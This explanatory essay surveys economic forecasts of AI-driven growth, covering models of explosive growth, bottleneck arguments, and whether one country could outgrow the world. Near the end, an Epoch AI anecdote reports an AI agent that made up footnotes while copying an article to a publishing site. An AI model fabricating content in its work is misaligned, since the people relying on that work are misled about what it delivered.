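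Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI take a different route in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They ask how cheap an AI worker has to be for growth to exceed 30 percent a year. In a model with fixed technology, where output buys both AI workers and ordinary capital, the condition is

$$\bar c \le s^{10/7}\times 150{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

where $\bar c$ is the cost of the AI that replaces one worker and $s$ is again the share of output invested. If people invest 20 percent, the cost has to be below about 15,000 dollars. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at almost exactly that cost by dividing a best guess at the brain's computing rate, $10^{15}$ operations a second, by the price of computing at the time. With a higher estimate of $10^{16}$, an AI worker would cost 150,000 dollars, and people would have to invest their entire output. Hardware prices that halve every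 2.5 years would close that gap in a little over eight years.

This calculation does not depend on progress in research, so it is a useful check on the other models. However, it leaves out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices from higher demand, and it assumes that software as efficient as the brain exists. Even at a 30 percent yearly rate of wear, people would need to invest about 40 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have done.

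Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument, after increasing returns from automated research and the growth of the AI workforce, is that automation could cause a one-off jump in output. If machines take over 90 percent of tasks and have practically unlimited capacity to do them, output would rise a hundredfold under a middling assumption about how much tasks depend on each other. That would mean growth of about 31 percent a year if the rise were spread over 17 years, or 12 percent over 40 years. They trust this argument least, because the world had nowhere near enough computing hardware to supply that capacity.

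They then consider nine counterarguments, including production bottlenecks, scarce inputs, difficulty getting AI to do what people want, slow automation and a preference for goods made by people. None seems decisive to them, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They take regulation seriously because training AI needs large, visible amounts of computing power, but they think it unlikely to block explosive growth, since software progress lowers those requirements over time and the gains would tempt governments to abandon joint restrictions. Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving between the 1780s and 1840s, but smugglers defeated the ban. Their judgement is about whether governments could hold back growth everywhere, though, and one country could still hold back its own growth while others grew.

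Epoch AI's later GATE model (2025) concerns the timing of automation. Trammell and Korinek group it with models in which AI speeds up its own development. In these models, machines take over nearly all research within several years, and fast growth follows. Trammell and Korinek caution that some elements of these models are speculative.

### Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and he considers stagnation highly plausible too. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, he tentatively gives explosive growth a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. In the most comprehensive survey he found, experts expected income per head to grow an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100. But the survey did not ask them about advanced AI or show them the longer record of accelerating growth.

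Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, thinks 30 percent growth is very unlikely. (Charles Jones, whose work appears in earlier sections, is a different economist.) He objects first to the historical argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again. The tenfold figure depends on how slow ancient growth was, which nobody knows well. The historical record firmly supports a past rise of about three percentage points, but it shows nothing like a rise of 30.

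Davidson accepts much of this, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent, and would have been wrong. That is a fair answer to anyone who rules out 30 percent growth because it sounds absurd, but it gives little reason to expect growth that fast.

Their more useful disagreement is about what the extra output would consist of. At 30 percent growth a year, incomes would rise roughly a thousandfold in 25 years. Benjamin Jones doubts that more machines could achieve this, even if AI did every task. More self-driving cars don't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires new vehicles and infrastructure, and the owners of the old ones would resist. Davidson answers that some people already consume a million dollars' worth of goods and services a year, about a hundred times average world income. Bringing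 everybody to that level in 18 years would require 30 percent growth a year, but it wouldn't require new kinds of goods.

Benjamin Jones points out that this is a theory of poorer people catching up, whereas the growth models describe the frontier. Many countries are poor because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he sees no explanation of how AI would fix these problems. Davidson thinks AI could at least supply the skills they lack. Benjamin Jones's point is somewhat persuasive for a rich country deciding whether to hold back on automation, because its citizens already own many of the things that would drive growth elsewhere.

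They also disagree about partial automation. Benjamin Jones calculates that output would rise by only 50 percent if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Davidson calculates that it would quadruple, because he assumes that plentiful output from some tasks makes up more easily for scarcity in others. With his assumption, the corresponding formula in *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives an eightfold rise, because it also accounts for displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks.

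Davidson and Benjamin Jones end up closer than their opening positions suggest. Jones finds 30 percent growth more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than as a sustained rate, and Davidson agrees that it becomes less plausible the longer it has to last. A decade at that rate would still open the elevenfold income gap calculated earlier.

### How fast factories and robots could reproduce

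The growth models treat all machines as a single good, though a power station cannot be built out of robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, instead uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. From the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries, and figures for the equipment each industry needs, Binder calculates the maximum rate at which an economy could grow if robots did the work and every industry reinvested its output. John von Neumann worked out the mathematics of this maximum rate.

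Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. If people consumed half the output and the rest was reinvested, output would double every 20 months. The current economy grows far more slowly, largely because people consume about four-fifths of output and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would achieve little without workers to staff them.

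Robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that a tenfold increase in their cost barely changes the result. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around 13,500 dollars. Binder calculates that a 30,000-dollar robot working around the clock in place of a 30-dollar-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If it replaced only 40 hours of work a week, payback would take 25 weeks, before counting electricity, repairs and supervision. That would still be a very good investment if the robot can do the job.

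The first doubling would take longer because the automated sector would start from almost nothing. Binder expects total output to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, models an automated sector that reinvests everything it produces and also receives a fixed share of the existing economy's output. If the sector doubles yearly and each dollar of output requires three dollars of capital, diverting 1 percent of GDP to it doubles total output in 7.7 years. Diverting 10 percent saves only about three years, shortening the doubling time to 4.4 years, because most of the expansion comes from the sector reinvesting its own output.

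Better production methods could speed this up. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets firms choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and older, more labour-intensive methods, and its central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. Resource limits would slow growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and thinks an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so he thinks the economy could absorb large increases in its costs. One reader of the paper objected that, by a quick calculation, extracting today's gold and silver output from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Manufacturers would presumably look for substitutes long before costs rose that far.

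These are the most concrete estimates of how fast machines could reproduce, but they are upper limits on physical expansion. Binder does not convert them into GDP, because prices would change too much. His work is also not fully independent of the other forecasts, because he works for Coefficient Giving, which published Davidson's report and funded Erdil and Besiroglu's review.

### What has to be true

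For growth to multiply, machines must be able to do physical work, including building and repairing one another, but they don't have to do every job. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can make machines without human help, consumption can grow fast even while shops, schools and restaurants still need people. In their example, capital accounts for a third of production in consumer industries, so a machine stock growing at 30 percent a year would raise consumption by about 10 percent a year. Binder likewise thinks industrial growth depends on automating construction, machining and assembly, not on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters.

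He expects general AI to bring this about because robots have mainly lacked competent control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and remotely controlled machines have also built underwater structures and performed surgery. These examples are good evidence that machines can do skilled physical work when something capable directs them. They are weaker evidence about cost, since people used remote control mostly where they couldn't go in person and could tolerate high expense. Current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but those tasks are much simpler than maintaining a steelworks.

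Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages will eventually make any robot that can do all human work worth buying, even if its price never falls. But if the robot cost ten times as much as a worker and wages rose by 2 percent a year, this would take 116 years. They also find little sign so far, in the supply chains for robots and computers, that a growth explosion led by machine-making has begun.

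A few tasks that only people could do would not stop growth immediately. Binder calculates that if people were still needed for one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But at one doubling a year, that would take little more than four years, so engineers would have to automate the last tasks quickly. If they failed, labour would become a fixed input again. In the land formula, if physical work that only people could do earned 15 percent of income, on top of land's 5 percent, growth would fall from 20 percent a year to 5 percent.

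## The case that a country which holds back would be outgrown

Full automation could make every country that adopts it grow quickly and still leave one of them producing nearly all of the world's output. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the whole world. Davidson also wrote the 2021 study of explosive growth, and the equation for growth that depends on an economy's size comes from the 2025 essay. He calls this essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

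### Why an early lead would widen

Davidson's first argument relies on superexponential growth, under which a larger automated economy grows faster than a smaller one. In Davidson's example, one country's output is 50 percent larger than another's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio between their outputs grows. Once output doubles every two years, the lead amounts to seven doublings, or a factor of 128, and the leader produces over 99 percent of their combined output. The table applies the same 14-year lead to other growth rates.

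| Yearly growth over the 14 years | Leader's output relative to the follower's | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 18% | 10 | 91% |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 128 | 99% |

The argument therefore depends on growth well above most of the forecasts described so far, and on that growth lasting. The leader's own output would have to rise 128-fold in those 14 years, and Ian Morris doubts the world has the resources for even a thirtyfold expansion. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology, machine labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

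### Trade and the need for a majority

Countries that trade share many sources of growth, so it may make more sense to compare the growth of trading blocs than of single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AI at once and the United States stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

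He doubts that the United States could negotiate a share larger than a quarter. Its share would shrink towards zero without a deal, so it would have little leverage, and a deal that kept everyone's share constant would seem natural and fair. But a country that already had more than half could do without a deal, so it could refuse any trade that didn't preserve its lead.

Davidson still thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce eight units for every three elsewhere, or a little over 70 percent of the total. The same relative increase would raise China's share from a fifth to two thirds.

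The British comparison is weak evidence for this. Davidson attributes Britain's rise to the Industrial Revolution, but his dates include more than two centuries before it, and Britain never came close to producing half of world output. The gap in growth rates is a better guide. For the United States to produce half of world output, its output would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's. If everyone else grew at 2 percent a year, that would take about seven and a half years with US growth of 18 percent a year, or 38 years with growth of 5 percent.

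A bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia could start with a majority of world output, about 50.5 percent by Davidson's figures. If Japan alone stayed out, the bloc would fall below half.

### Supply chains that cross borders

Growth models usually treat output as one quantity, but an economy needs roads, robots, solar panels and thousands of other things, and no country makes them all. Davidson's main example is semiconductors. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips.

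He replies that a country might accept the loss. Suppose a country with more than half of world output stops trading, and output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. The country still has more than half of the total, and if its economy doubles every year or faster, it soon recovers. Threatening to stop trading might also win it a favourable trade deal, or it could withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grows more slowly for a while but never falls.

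This reply assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its production while the rest of the world lost half, the two sides would then produce the same amount. A leader that depended on a few foreign suppliers could lose its majority by cutting them off.

### Copying and selling technology

Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of technology between and within countries, the hardest objection to answer. Copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century, and AI seems easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to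 a model can also train their own models on its output, and anyone who obtains a robot can take it apart.

A government could try to stop this, but its own companies would compete to sell AI services and machines abroad. Each sale would make the seller's country richer, but foreigners would also learn something from it, and the companies would have no reason to weigh that against their profits. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make its citizens poorer, at least at first.

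Davidson expects these sales to be very large because AI is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. He imagines American AI systems instructing workers in Germany on how to use German factories to build new kinds of robots. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The robots would then build more robots in Germany, so each new generation of machines would start out spread across the world. Davidson leaves open the possibility that American companies might still buy up the factories or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything.

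He sees two ways a government might still try to block diffusion. A small group could seize power in the leading country, use obedient AI systems to run the government and economy, and forbid any trade it chose. Or the United States and its allies could extend their current export controls on AI chips to try to outgrow authoritarian countries, and a bloc led by China could do the same to them.

### The precedent a bloc would set

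If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join, and a bloc of countries would face the same worry. Davidson suggests that some might join anyway, accepting the risk as people who stage coups do, and that AI might let members make binding promises not to split again. He puts more weight on shared ideology, which might lead democracies to band together against outsiders without later turning on one another, and on the fact that a single country's government can stop half its economy from breaking away.

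He thinks the leader or its bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world, provided it has more than half of world output, accepts a temporary loss, acts as one and works hard to keep its technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country will make the effort, or how fast technology would spread once AGI exists.

### Unclaimed resources in space

A leader could also take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an enormous economic advantage. Davidson treats this as a separate argument because it holds even if an economy's growth doesn't depend on its size.

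It is unclear whether a country could take a larger share of the resources in space than it already has of world output. A country with 60 percent of output might get only 60 percent of them, especially if other countries saw that losing the race would leave them at its mercy. But arriving first could bring advantages that let one country take nearly everything. Davidson doesn't try to settle the question.

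Even if countries divided the solar system's energy in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent. A country that produced 90 percent of world output because it had better technology would eventually run out of things to discover, and others would catch up. But if it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it would keep that share even after others matched its technology.

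### Kokotajlo's stronger version

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. In a comment on Forethought's essay, he argues that people will still leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI makes a country's economy and research advance 100 times as fast as normal, engineers elsewhere may still need months or years to copy its products, which will be obsolete by then. Secrets would also be harder to steal if AI systems did all the sensitive work, because no human employee would know enough to leak them and no human spy could join the team. He thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

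Davidson answers that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because the copier starts with more clues. He also thinks companies reveal more through sales and publications than spies obtain. The two are imagining different followers. Davidson has in mind a Europe that uses Chinese AI six months behind the best, or buys American AI, while Kokotajlo is thinking of people without comparable AI. Davidson then concedes that if AI were improving fast enough, copiers might be unable to close a six-month gap. He adds that they might still catch up once AI progress slowed, if factories and robots had years of expansion ahead.

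The comment draws on an argument Kokotajlo made in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He supposes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He claims that a 30-year technological lead would often have been enough to defeat the rest of the world during the past 300 years, so a lead of four months to three years might be enough in an AI transition. Britain's old export ban failed, but he thinks a single AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy.

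He later described a "big mistake" in this reasoning in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a rival can work through three years' worth of discoveries at the old pace in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need ten times as many secret discoveries. He compares the leader and its rival to two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The gap stays at three seconds as they speed up, but it shrinks if a strong wind, representing public discoveries, pushes both cars along. The correction matters less if the leader makes nearly all the discoveries itself, which is closer to what he described in 2025.

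A country with a lead of months would also need to build machines fast enough to use it. Davidson thinks it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. If the company had $1 trillion worth of machines and nine months before rivals matched its AI, it would have to double its stock every month to overtake the $400 trillion worth owned by everyone else. He expects doubling to take about a year soon after AGI arrives, though he later added that AI might by then have improved enough to make it faster. At one doubling a year, a country with a quarter of the world's machines would need about 19 months to overtake the rest, even if the rest stopped growing, and a country with 1 percent would need more than six years. Kokotajlo's claim about small countries and short leads therefore requires factories that can reproduce themselves in weeks.

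Kokotajlo's claim about secrecy also concerns the future. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he recalls security experts at major AI companies telling him that the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated them already. In *AI 2040*, a plan he discussed with Lawfare, he and his co-authors have since proposed that the United States and China delay superintelligence together instead of racing, and be highly transparent with each other about AI research.

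### The White House report

The US government has published a much milder version of the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, like the one that followed industrialization. The Council leaves the question open and turns to what it can measure today. It says that AI able to do every human task would lead to explosive growth and a very different world, but that such AI is generally outside the scope of its analysis.

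The growth estimates they collect are therefore much smaller than Davidson's. They include estimates from Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs, and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, with Hanson's model of full automation added for comparison. The last two columns of the table below show the yearly growth premium each estimate implies and the loss to a country that got none of the benefit for ten years.

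| Estimate | Extra output after 10 years | Extra growth a year | Shortfall without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 0.1–0.2 points | 1–2% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 0.7 points | 7% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 1.8–3.8 points | 17–31% |
| Hanson (full automation) | 27 times as much | about 41 points | 96% |

AI investment raised US GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. The Council suggests this shows that the lowest estimates are already too low, but it doesn't, because those estimates concern gains from using AI, and the Council itself notes that the 1.3 percent comes before any productivity gain.

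The report ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. American companies received 109 billion dollars of private AI investment in 2024, compared with 9 billion in China, although another dataset in the report puts the US figure at 94 billion. These figures exclude government spending on AI, which in China was an estimated 56 billion dollars in 2025. In May 2025, the United States had about 74 percent of the AI computing capacity recorded in a dataset that covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's large clusters of AI chips.

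AI use is much less concentrated. The United States accounted for only 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly for lack of electricity. Seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months. These figures support Davidson's doubt that a leader could keep AI to itself.

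US policy could make that harder still. The Council describes a strategy of global dominance through technology exports, and welcomes a European commitment to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Exports may bring revenue and influence, but they also spread the technology, and Davidson says a country must prevent that spread if it wants to outgrow its customers.

The Council is not neutral, and much of its report praises the administration it serves. Tara Sinclair, an economist at George Washington University, expects AI to take 20 or 30 years to become really transformative, because people have to create new businesses to make use of it. Her remarks appear in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution*.

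### A country that abstains altogether

Davidson and the Council mainly compare countries that all use AI, some more successfully than others. A country that refused AI altogether would be in a weaker position than any of Davidson's follower countries, because its growth would not accelerate. Having most of the world's output would not protect it. Suppose the bloc with 50.5 percent of output abstained and kept growing at 2 percent a year, while everyone else adopted AI and grew at 18 percent. After ten years the adopters would produce about 81 percent of world output, even if they kept trading and guarded no secrets.

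Diffusion would also help a country that abstains from AI less. In Davidson's German example, foreign AI teaches local workers to build new machines in local factories, which a ban on using AI would prevent. The country's engineers could still study foreign products, but without AI they would work at the human speed that Kokotajlo describes. His correction about shrinking leads wouldn't apply to them, since it assumes that the follower also speeds up.

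A country that bought advanced AI from abroad instead of building its own would avoid these problems for as long as foreign suppliers kept selling to it, and it could tax the new factories on its territory.

The Council's estimates for narrow AI suggest that a rich country could tolerate even complete refusal, since its output after ten years would be at most about 31 percent lower than it could have been. The country would be outgrown in Davidson's sense only if AI went on to automate most work, including physical work. In that case, even a temporary refusal, if long enough, could leave it permanently worse off, because other countries might claim the resources of space before the refusal ended.

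## The case that bottlenecks keep the growth premium small

Most forecasts of growth above 30 percent a year assume that machines will do nearly all work, or at least all the work of making more machines. Economists who expect a much smaller growth premium doubt that output can rise very far while some necessary tasks still take people as long as before, even if AI keeps improving. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and the AI industry to this point.

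### How slow tasks limit output

A hospital whose paperwork, scheduling and diagnoses cost nothing can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after. Nursing is then what Jones and Tonetti call a weak link. Weak links matter when tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. With an elasticity of 0.5 and $n$ equally important tasks, output $Y$ depends on the amount $y_i$ of each task as follows:

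$$\frac{1}{Y}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{y_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{y_n}\right)$$

Suppose people do one unit of every task, so output is also 1. Machines then make half of the tasks nearly free, and firms do as much of them as they like. The terms for those tasks shrink to zero, the right-hand side falls to one half, and output doubles. If 90 percent of the tasks become nearly free, output rises tenfold. Making the automated tasks even cheaper would add almost nothing.

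The calculation so far assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks has twice as many workers in the first case, and output rises fourfold. In the second case, each has ten times as many, and output rises a hundredfold. The table also shows results for the lower elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

| Share of tasks nearly free | Elasticity 0.5, workers idle | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers idle | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
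|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The gains come late, because in every column, going from 90 to 99 percent automation multiplies output by the same factor as automating the first 90 percent. Short of full automation, output has a ceiling. Once the economy reaches that ceiling, growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do.

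But the ceiling can be very high. A hundredfold rise, which is also the one-off jump that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated, would mean growth of about 26 percent a year if it took 20 years. Bottlenecks therefore keep the premium small only if the elasticity is low or automation proceeds slowly.

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks well. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5, which comes from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below one to above one, and above one the ceiling disappears. Jones and Tonetti argue for 0.5 or less. Surveys typically put the elasticity between capital and labour around 0.5, and that figure already reflects firms' ability to shift tasks to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. This is reasonable, but the estimates come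 from ordinary price changes. They are a doubtful guide to what firms would do if most tasks became free, because firms would then have a strong reason to redesign production around the scarce ones.

### Cost disease

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019, in a model where machines take over a growing share of tasks. They connect it to Baumol's cost disease, in which people spend a smaller share of their income on goods that become cheap and a larger share on things that still take as much labour as before, such as nursing or teaching. The fast-improving parts of the economy therefore contribute less and less to its overall growth.

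A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers and related equipment peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing has become so cheap that it earns a smaller share of income despite the vast increase in its quantity.

In the model that Aghion and his co-authors use, growth can still become explosive if machines fully automate the production of both goods and ideas. They disagree with the forecasts of very fast growth about how soon the last tasks will be automated, a question Jones and Tonetti try to answer from the historical record.

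### Jones and Tonetti's projections

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the economy would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity after 1950 if firms had stopped automating more tasks that year, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

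The direction of this result is more believable than its size. In the January draft by Jones and Tonetti, which used an elasticity of 0.5, the loss was 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. The summary of their February talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributes around half of past growth to automation. In the March draft, if ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation was twice the true pace, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve at their tasks drops from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

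In their simplest projection, AI becomes infinitely productive at everything people do at a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by just 18 percent if the displaced workers stayed idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as existing workers, the same formula would give about 48 percent, or 2 extra points of growth a year over 20 years.

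The full model adds a feedback loop. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds.

If AI acts like ordinary automation, machines keep improving relative to people by 3.6 points a year, as they have across private business. Growth then rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. Whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 percent to people makes no visible difference for the next 75 years.

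The scenario that treats AI as a break with the past assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year relative to people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual trend. It exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so the model's equations must stop holding before then.

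Even ordinary automation leads to very fast growth in the end. If the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually settles at

$$g=\frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth and $\Phi$ measures the strength of the feedback loop. With $\Phi$ at 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, the result is 19 percent a year. At 0.8 it would be 4 percent, and above 1 growth accelerates without limit. So the model says little about the distant future. Its slow start is sturdier: in the January draft $\Phi$ was 1.4, enough for an eventual explosion, and incomes in 2060 were still only 19 percent above trend.

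The weak point is the assumed pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti take from history rather than from what AI systems can do. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation much earlier. Past automation went industry by industry, with different machines for each. If a single kind of AI could learn most jobs, the historical pace would be a poor guide, though physical jobs would still require someone to build the machines.

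### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu's estimate covers only the next ten years and needs no model of the distant future. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in productivity equals the share of tasks that a technology affects times the average cost saving on them. He fills this in as follows:

1. AI could affect about 20 percent of US job tasks.
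2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI saves about 27 percent of the labour cost of such a task. Because tasks also need capital, that comes to about 14 percent of their total cost.

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu calculates that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66 percent over a decade. He lowers this to roughly 0.5 percent because the existing studies mostly look at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

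The theorem is standard, and people who reject the estimate mostly dispute the three inputs. The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling each one makes the estimate eight times as large. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, more than he expects in a decade. Acemoglu's inputs come from studies from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems could work for hours on their own. The calculation counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new drugs or materials that AI helps invent.

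Other institutions using similar methods also estimate small gains. Economists at the OECD estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adapts Acemoglu's framework, counting a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects that AI will raise GDP by about 1.5 percent by 2035. That figure is a total for the decade, so it is closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to the forecasts of roughly 1.5 points a year with which Korinek and colleagues group it.

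### Three scenarios for 2030

The paper by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, puts these views into one model. The institute belongs to an AI developer, but Charles Jones is a coauthor, so the weak-links argument is well represented. The model's three scenarios all use an elasticity of 0.5 and start from the same estimates for mid-2026. They differ in how fast AI improves and spreads, and in how often it replaces workers.

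| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
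| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

The mechanism is close to Acemoglu's. Multiplying the share of work by the gain on it (in logarithms) and by labour's 60 percent share of income gives productivity gains of about 0.7, 3 and 14 percent, almost exactly what the full model produces. GDP rises by more because firms also buy more equipment. In the extreme scenario, it rises by 21 percent if capital is slow to expand and by 43 percent if firms can get as much capital as they want at an unchanged cost.

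Growth of 15 percent is therefore possible even with strong bottlenecks if AI takes over work quickly enough, but it may not last. In these scenarios, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. Once it had spread through all of that work, growth would slow unless AI kept getting better at it or machines took over physical work too. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. They also attribute very little of the growth to faster research, and they acknowledge that this is probably an underestimate.

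They call the scenarios illustrations, not predictions, and attach no probabilities to them. But they did ask 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, use and effects, and fed the answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, though the middle half of the results ran from 3 to 10 percent. That median is near the roughly 5 percent growth that the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey mentioned earlier expected in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly.

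### What the data show so far

Since 1947, US GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year on average and productivity by about 2 percent, according to MIT. GDP growth reached 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025, but part of that came from spending on AI equipment, and the gain from using AI still looks small.

Adoption is wider than this suggests, but shallow. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau data showing that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. Most of these firms used it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time.

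Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that by early 2026, leading models matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks, while their economic effects remained muted. An Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over three parts of his job to AI. One agent copied an article to a publishing site, and the result looked impressive at first, but the agent had made up the footnotes. Newer models may well copy the article correctly. But even if AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff do, he argues, the hard part of the job would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

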